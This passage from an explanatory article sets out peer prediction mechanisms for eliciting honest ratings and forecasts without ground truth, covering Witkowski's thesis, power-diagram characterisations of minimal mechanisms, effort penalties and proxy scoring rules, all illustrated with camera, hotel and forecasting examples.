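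The basic mechanism needs no such number because Ben states his second forecast himself. This is an advantage in theory, but it does little to motivate him. His experience barely changes what he expects of others, so even with this mechanism an honest second forecast earns him only 0.0002 more than one that barely differs from his first. Scaling up that difference enough to compensate him for testing a camera would make everyone's payments enormous.

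### What the mechanisms cost

Like RBTS, both mechanisms handle only two signals. With three signals, such as "good", "middling" and "bad", a forecast is a set of three probabilities, so a change in it is no longer simply a move up or down.

Even with two signals, people have to answer a question about others before they have anything to report themselves. This requires more of them than classical peer prediction does, but no more than BTS or RBTS. Witkowski and Parkes listed removing the belief report as future work. The site also can't turn the ratings into a forecast that every buyer would accept, as it could with a common prior. It can only publish the share of satisfied buyers, as Hotwire and eBay did, and leave each reader to combine this with her own beliefs.

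More seriously, the mechanisms can't collect opinions people already hold, which excludes ordinary opinion polls. Suppose the site uses a step of 0.1, and Anna's forecast is already 0.764 because she used a friend's camera of the same model before ordering her own. She can reach a scored value of 0.764 by stating 0.705 and reporting high, or by stating 0.955 and reporting low, and she earns the same either way. The site would have to know that her first answer came before her first experience, which is easier to ensure for a hotel stay than for a popular camera.

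People can also differ in ways that private priors do not cover. A buyer may believe that her taste is the opposite of other people's, perhaps because she likes complicated cameras. After a good experience she lowers her forecast for others, so the basic mechanism records a bad experience. Radanovic and Faltings (2015), in *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs*, argue that no mechanism can make honesty everyone's only best reply if people may differ in this way. Their proof compares a person who thinks others perceive things as she does with one who thinks others swap two of the answers. When both have the same experience, the first expects to earn from one answer what the second expects to earn from the other, so a payment rule that makes the first honest makes the second lie. Witkowski and Parkes avoid this problem by assuming that each buyer thinks others experience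 the product much as she does, however much she disagrees with them about how good it is likely to be.

### Whether people can forecast one another

All this is useful only if ordinary people can state how likely others are to agree with them. As evidence that they can, Witkowski and Parkes cite an experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, which compared social and financial incentive schemes in an online labour market. Workers carried out a content analysis, which involves judging and sorting material and is often given to research assistants in the social sciences. They did better than chance overall, though results varied a good deal with the difficulty of the task. Accuracy improved when workers had to think about how their peers would respond and also had money at stake. Most other schemes had weak effects, and workers in India did significantly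 worse than those in the United States under every scheme. According to Witkowski and Parkes, BTS produced the best answers of all the schemes.

This result is encouraging for the shadow mechanism's questions, since BTS asks for the same two kinds of report, but it is much weaker evidence that the payments work. Shaw and colleagues measured the quality of the workers' answers, not of their forecasts of one another. The improvement may also have come from having to consider other people's answers with money at stake, whatever the formula. And BTS collects both reports after the worker has seen the material, so the experiment did not test whether people would give a sensible forecast beforehand, or remember to come back and finish.

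Lehmann's *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. The most promising trial in the review is by Karger and colleagues, who recruited 1,284 people online for ten forecasting tasks. Some received no reward for accuracy, some were rewarded for being close to the truth, and some for correctly predicting the forecasts of a separate group of proven forecasters. Those who had to predict the proven forecasters were significantly more accurate than those without a reward. But they may have treated the proven forecasters as a stand-in for the truth, and a camera buyer has no reason to think of the next customer that way.

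Lehmann mostly blames complexity, because a payment can't influence people who don't see how their answers affect it. The compact mechanism does fairly well by this standard. An operator could tell buyers that it will average their prediction with their later rating and pay them according to how well the average predicts someone else's rating. It is harder to explain why a buyer should not then adjust her prediction, and she would have to trust the operator on that point.

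## The doctoral thesis and mechanisms that ask only for the answer

Classical peer prediction asks each buyer only for a rating, which makes it a minimal mechanism. The 2012 mechanisms also ask for at least one forecast, and many people who would give a rating may not bother to state a probability. Witkowski and Parkes next tried to drop the forecast without requiring the operator to know everyone's posterior beliefs.

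### Learning the prior from ratings

To run classical peer prediction on the camera, a site needs both posteriors, 0.764 and 0.339. Shadowing can work with a single number if the site shadows around the same fixed value y for everyone. As in RBTS, reporting high instead of low then changes Anna's expected score by 4δ(p − y), where p is her posterior, so she does best to be honest whenever y lies between her two posteriors. The prior probability of a high signal, here 0.59, always lies between them because it is a weighted average of the two.

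In *Learning the Prior in Minimal Peer Prediction*, Witkowski and Parkes (2013) take y from the ratings themselves. The site shadows around the observed share of high reports and delays all payments until this share is accurate enough. The site has to count ratings of other products, because among buyers of one good camera the share would approach 0.8. That is above both posteriors, so a satisfied buyer would do better to report low.

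The site pays the people who supply the estimate by the same rule as everyone else, so they also have a reason to be honest, though they have to wait for their money. The past ratings that Miller and colleagues wanted to use, by contrast, had to be honest without payment.

Witkowski and Parkes prove that honesty is strictly the best reply once the number of reports passes a certain bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, if each of 76 cameras gets one honest rating, the observed share lies between 0.339 and 0.764 with a probability of at least 99 per cent. In the hotel example from Witkowski's lecture, the prior of 0.25 is only 0.07 above the lower posterior, so the same probability requires 470 hotels. An operator who doesn't know the posteriors can't tell which case applies and has to assume some minimum distance between them and the prior.

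Dasgupta and Ghosh, also in 2013, used several products in another way. They studied crowdsourced judgements such as peer grading in online courses, where people choose how much effort to make as well as what to report. Their rule rewards two people when their answers to the same question match and penalises them when their answers to different questions match. Suppose Anna gains 1 if she and Ben give the same camera the same rating, and loses 1 if her rating of a second camera matches his rating of a third. If both are honest, their ratings match with probability 0.722 for the same camera and 0.516 for different cameras, so her expected gain is 0.206. If both always report high, the reward and the penalty cancel and she earns nothing.

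This removes the incentive for everyone to give the same false answer, as people did in Gao and colleagues' experiment, though swapping "high" and "low" still pays as much as honesty. The site needs neither a prior nor a long waiting period. But each person must answer several questions and have the same prior beliefs about each of them, which is possible for a student marking ten essays but not for someone who rarely buys a camera.

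### Paying for effort and charging for disagreement

In *Dwelling on the Negative*, Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues (2013) studied workers who rank two objects, such as two essays. Workers differ in quality, meaning the probability that they find the correct ranking if they try, and trying takes effort. The operator pays a worker if she agrees with another worker and may charge her if she disagrees.

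Suppose effort costs the equivalent of one dollar, the other workers are right with probability 0.9, and someone who guesses agrees with them half the time. A worker of quality 0.75 then agrees with a peer with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The table compares two payment rules after subtracting the cost of effort.

| Worker | Chance of agreement | $2.50 for agreeing, −$2.50 for disagreeing | $5 for agreeing, nothing for disagreeing |
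|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, quality 0.9 | 0.82 | $0.60 | $3.10 |
| Tries, quality 0.75 | 0.70 | $0 | $2.50 |
| Tries, quality 0.6 | 0.58 | −$0.60 | $1.90 |
| Guesses | 0.50 | $0 | $2.50 |

Under both rules, effort pays better than guessing only for workers above 0.75. With the penalty, weaker workers have nothing to gain by taking part, and a slightly larger penalty would make them lose money on average by guessing. Without the penalty, they join and guess, which lowers the chance of agreement for everyone else.

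Witkowski and colleagues first assume that the operator can check workers' quality and exclude those below the threshold. Even then, forbidding negative payments raises the expected cost by a factor of two to five. In the example, the operator pays a worker of quality 0.9 an average of $4.10 instead of $1.60. They then drop this assumption and show that suitable penalties lead workers below any chosen threshold to choose not to participate. The expected cost equals that of the cheapest scheme in which the operator can check quality.

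The saving depends on being able to charge workers, which a platform might do by taking a deposit, and on workers knowing how good they are. An overconfident worker of quality 0.6 would join and lose money, while a good worker who underrates herself would stay away.

### What later work took from the thesis

Witkowski's thesis, *Robust Peer Prediction Mechanisms*, followed in 2014. Frongillo and Witkowski's 2016 paper, *A Geometric Method to Construct Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms*, adopted the thesis's measure of effort incentives. The measure is a person's expected pay if she makes the effort and reports honestly, minus the most she could expect if she made no effort and chose her answer in advance. Her peer is assumed honest and diligent in both cases. Under classical peer prediction, for example, it is the 0.074 that a camera buyer gains by trying the camera.

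*A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction* (Frongillo and Witkowski, 2017) also cites the thesis and the 2012 paper for a broader version of RBTS. This version needs only two participants if there are two signals, and three if there are more.

The thesis is also credited with comparing shadowing to the 1/p mechanism of Jurca and Faltings. The 1/p mechanism builds on output agreement, which pays 1 if two reports match and 0 otherwise. Under output agreement, honest reporting is the best strategy only if people always think their own answer is the one a peer is most likely to give. To encourage rarer answers, the 1/p mechanism pays 1/y for a match, where y is the probability the operator assigned to that answer beforehand. A match on an answer with probability 0.1 therefore pays 10.

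Under the 1/p mechanism, a person's best answer is the one whose probability has risen most in proportion to the operator's prior probability, while under shadowing it is the one whose probability has risen most in absolute terms. These are the same answer when there are only two signals, because one probability can rise only if the other falls, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose a website asks whether an advertisement is fraudulent, tasteless or acceptable, and its prior probabilities for the three answers are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95. After seeing the advertisement, Anna thinks a peer will give these answers with probabilities 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97. Her best answer is "fraudulent" under the 1/p mechanism and "acceptable" under shadowing.

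The probability of "fraudulent" has doubled, so the 1/p mechanism rewards that answer most. The probability of "acceptable" has risen by 0.02 and that of "fraudulent" by only 0.01, so shadowing rewards "acceptable" most. Shadowing therefore gives Anna a reason to lie if she holds this posterior because she thinks the advertisement is fraudulent, and the 1/p mechanism gives her one if she holds it because she finds the advertisement acceptable. The thesis found that each mechanism rewards honesty for some beliefs for which the other does not.

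### One region for each answer

Frongillo and Witkowski asked for which sets of beliefs some minimal mechanism can make people honest. Such a mechanism is a table of payments, with a row for each answer a person can give and a column for each answer her peer can give. Her posterior belief about her peer's answer determines which row has the highest expected pay, so the table divides all possible posteriors into regions, one for each answer. The mechanism makes people honest exactly when each person's posterior after a given signal lies in the region for that signal.

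With two signals, there is a single cut-off, and people report high if they think the probability of another person reporting high is above it, and low if they think it is below. Output agreement has its cut-off at 0.5. Suppose guests at a popular hotel put the chance that another guest will report a good stay at 0.9 after a good stay and 0.7 after a bad one. Under output agreement, they all do best to report a good stay. Shadowing around 0.8 puts the cut-off between the two probabilities, so guests who had a bad stay do best to report a bad one.

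The cut-off also explains why classical peer prediction can fail when the operator's prior is wrong. Under the quadratic rule, the cut-off is halfway between the two posteriors the operator uses. When the site's operator wrongly believed that cameras were good with probability 0.1, the cut-off was 0.273, which is below even a disappointed buyer's posterior.

If buyers differ too much, no single cut-off works for all of them. Ben, who loves the brand, needs a cut-off between 0.85 and 0.9, while the ordinary camera buyer needs one between 0.339 and 0.764. These ranges don't overlap, so a minimal mechanism with one payment table for everybody cannot get both to report honestly. Jurca and Faltings had already observed in 2011 that every minimal mechanism needs some restriction on beliefs, but they had not worked out which restrictions would be sufficient.

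With three signals, one can draw the posteriors as points in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty that the peer will give one particular answer. Frongillo and Witkowski prove that the possible divisions of this triangle, and of its counterparts for more signals, are exactly the power diagrams. A power diagram has one point, called a site, and one number, called a weight, for each region. A posterior p belongs to the region whose site v and weight w make

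‖p − v‖² − w

smallest, where ‖p − v‖ is the ordinary distance between p and v. If all weights are equal, every posterior simply belongs to the nearest site, and the result is a Voronoi diagram. A larger weight enlarges a region at its neighbours' expense.

The proof is short. Take the row of payments for an answer as its site v, and let its weight be ‖v‖². Multiplying out the expression above then leaves

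‖p‖² − 2 p·v.

Here p·v is the expected pay for that answer, calculated by multiplying each payment in the row by the probability of the corresponding peer report and adding the results. Since ‖p‖² is the same for every answer, the answer with the smallest value has the highest expected pay. Conversely, one can turn any set of sites and weights into payments by paying v(x) − ½‖v‖² + ½w when the peer reports x, where v(x) is the entry of v for that report.

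The regions of a power diagram have straight edges and no dents, and each edge is perpendicular to the line between the sites of the two regions it separates. If an operator's assumptions about beliefs require a dented region, the result shows, before anyone tries to design a mechanism, that no payment table will give people an incentive to answer honestly.

### Choosing the payments

A second theorem covers divisions in which all the regions meet at a single point that gives every answer a positive probability. The payments are then unique, except that the operator can multiply them all by the same positive number and add an amount that depends only on the peer's report. Neither change affects which answer is best. Output agreement, the 1/p mechanism and shadowing all meet this condition, so apart from these changes, each is the only mechanism that works for exactly its own set of beliefs.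 With two signals, shadowing and the 1/p mechanism have the same cut-off, so they are the same mechanism apart from these changes.

The theorem doesn't apply if the assumptions leave some posteriors unassigned. For example, if the operator knows only that everyone gives her own answer a probability above 0.6, several quite different tables will work.

Uniqueness makes it easy to find the strongest incentive for effort within a budget. The operator subtracts the smallest payment in each column of the table from every payment in that column, then scales up the whole table until the largest payment equals the budget. For shadowing around 0.59 and a budget of 1, the resulting table pays 0.695 for agreement on high, 1 for agreement on low and nothing for disagreement. A camera buyer who makes no effort expects 0.41 whichever answer she gives, while one who tries the camera and is honest expects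 0.584. The incentive is therefore 0.174, compared with 0.132 for output agreement with the same budget. Frongillo and Witkowski point out that this method doesn't guarantee any particular amount of effort, because people's posteriors can lie arbitrarily close to the point where the regions meet.

They also used the geometry to build a new mechanism, which favours the answer whose probability of disagreement has fallen by the largest proportion. In the advertising example, this answer is "acceptable", whose probability of disagreement has fallen from 0.05 to 0.03. Suppose a hotel site uses the mechanism with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for good, middling and bad stays. With a budget of 1, the following payments best reward effort.

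| Guest's report | Peer reports good | Peer reports middling | Peer reports bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Middling | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Bad | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1 |

Unlike the 1/p mechanism, this one pays for some disagreements. A guest who reports a bad stay earns 0.40 if her peer reports a middling one.

Frongillo and Witkowski show that any minimal mechanism can be written as classical peer prediction with a suitable proper scoring rule and suitable numbers in place of the posteriors, although those numbers need not be actual probabilities. If the regions meet at one point, as above, the quadratic scoring rule is enough.

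When classical peer prediction uses the quadratic rule and the operator's best estimates of the posteriors, it also tolerates larger errors in those estimates than any other minimal mechanism. Jurca and Faltings had fixed the tolerance in advance and searched for payments that achieved it. The geometric solution puts each boundary halfway between two estimated posteriors, so the incentive to report honestly holds for any error smaller than half the distance between the closest pair. For the camera, the boundary is 0.552, and either posterior can be wrong by almost 0.213.

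This tolerance weakens the incentive for effort. With a budget of 1, the best incentive for trying the camera is 0.158 when the cut-off is 0.552, compared with 0.174 when it is 0.59. But at 0.59, a satisfied buyer's posterior can be only 0.174 lower than expected before she starts to lie. An operator that is unsure of its estimates might reasonably accept the weaker incentive.

### From ratings to forecasts

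According to the Frankfurt School, Witkowski held postdoctoral positions at ETH Zurich and with the Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania. The project ran a forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions. In his 2015 lecture, Witkowski says it gave more weight to forecasters who had been accurate on questions that had already closed. This weighting doesn't help when all the questions close at the same time, as they do for the fifty states in a US presidential election. Questions that take years to close are also a problem, because few forecasters in 2017 would have waited until 2030 to be paid for predicting whether people would reach Mars by then.

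Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, score a forecast y before the outcome is known by comparing it with another estimate z, the proxy. The score is 1 − (y − z)², which is the quadratic rule with z in place of the outcome. If the true probability is θ and the proxy equals θ on average, the forecaster's expected score is

1 − (y − θ)² − the variance of z.

She can influence only the middle term, so her best strategy is to report θ, or her best estimate of it. This holds even if the proxy is wrong every time, as long as its errors average to zero.

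Witkowski and colleagues computed their proxy by pushing the average forecast m away from one half with the formula m²/(m² + (1 − m)²). An average of 0.7 becomes 0.845. The adjustment makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time or one that lands heads 20 per cent of the time, and two people each see one separate flip. If both see heads, each will forecast heads with probability 0.68, but someone who knew both results would forecast 0.76.

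Witkowski and colleagues tested the proxy on 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions from the project's third year. For each of 210 pairs of forecasters, they used 30 questions with known outcomes to decide who was better, and then checked whether proxy scores on 30 other questions picked the same person. The proxy scores did so 65 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for scores based on real outcomes. Thirty outcomes are an imperfect guide to skill, and after allowing for this, the researchers estimate that proxy scores identify the better forecaster 73 per cent of the time and real outcomes 82 per cent. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcomes, presumably because they are less subject to luck.

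The test concerned accuracy, not incentives. If forecasters knew the site would score them against the average of their forecasts, they could agree on a false forecast, as in other forms of peer prediction. A forecaster who was right when the crowd was wrong would also score badly until the outcome was known.

Proxy scores did better when Witkowski and colleagues calculated them on the same 30 questions that later decided who was the better forecaster. The scores identified that forecaster 71 per cent of the time, as often as scores based on real outcomes from 30 other questions. All the forecasts came from the first week of each question, so a forecasting project could use proxy scores to weight its forecasters while the questions were still open.
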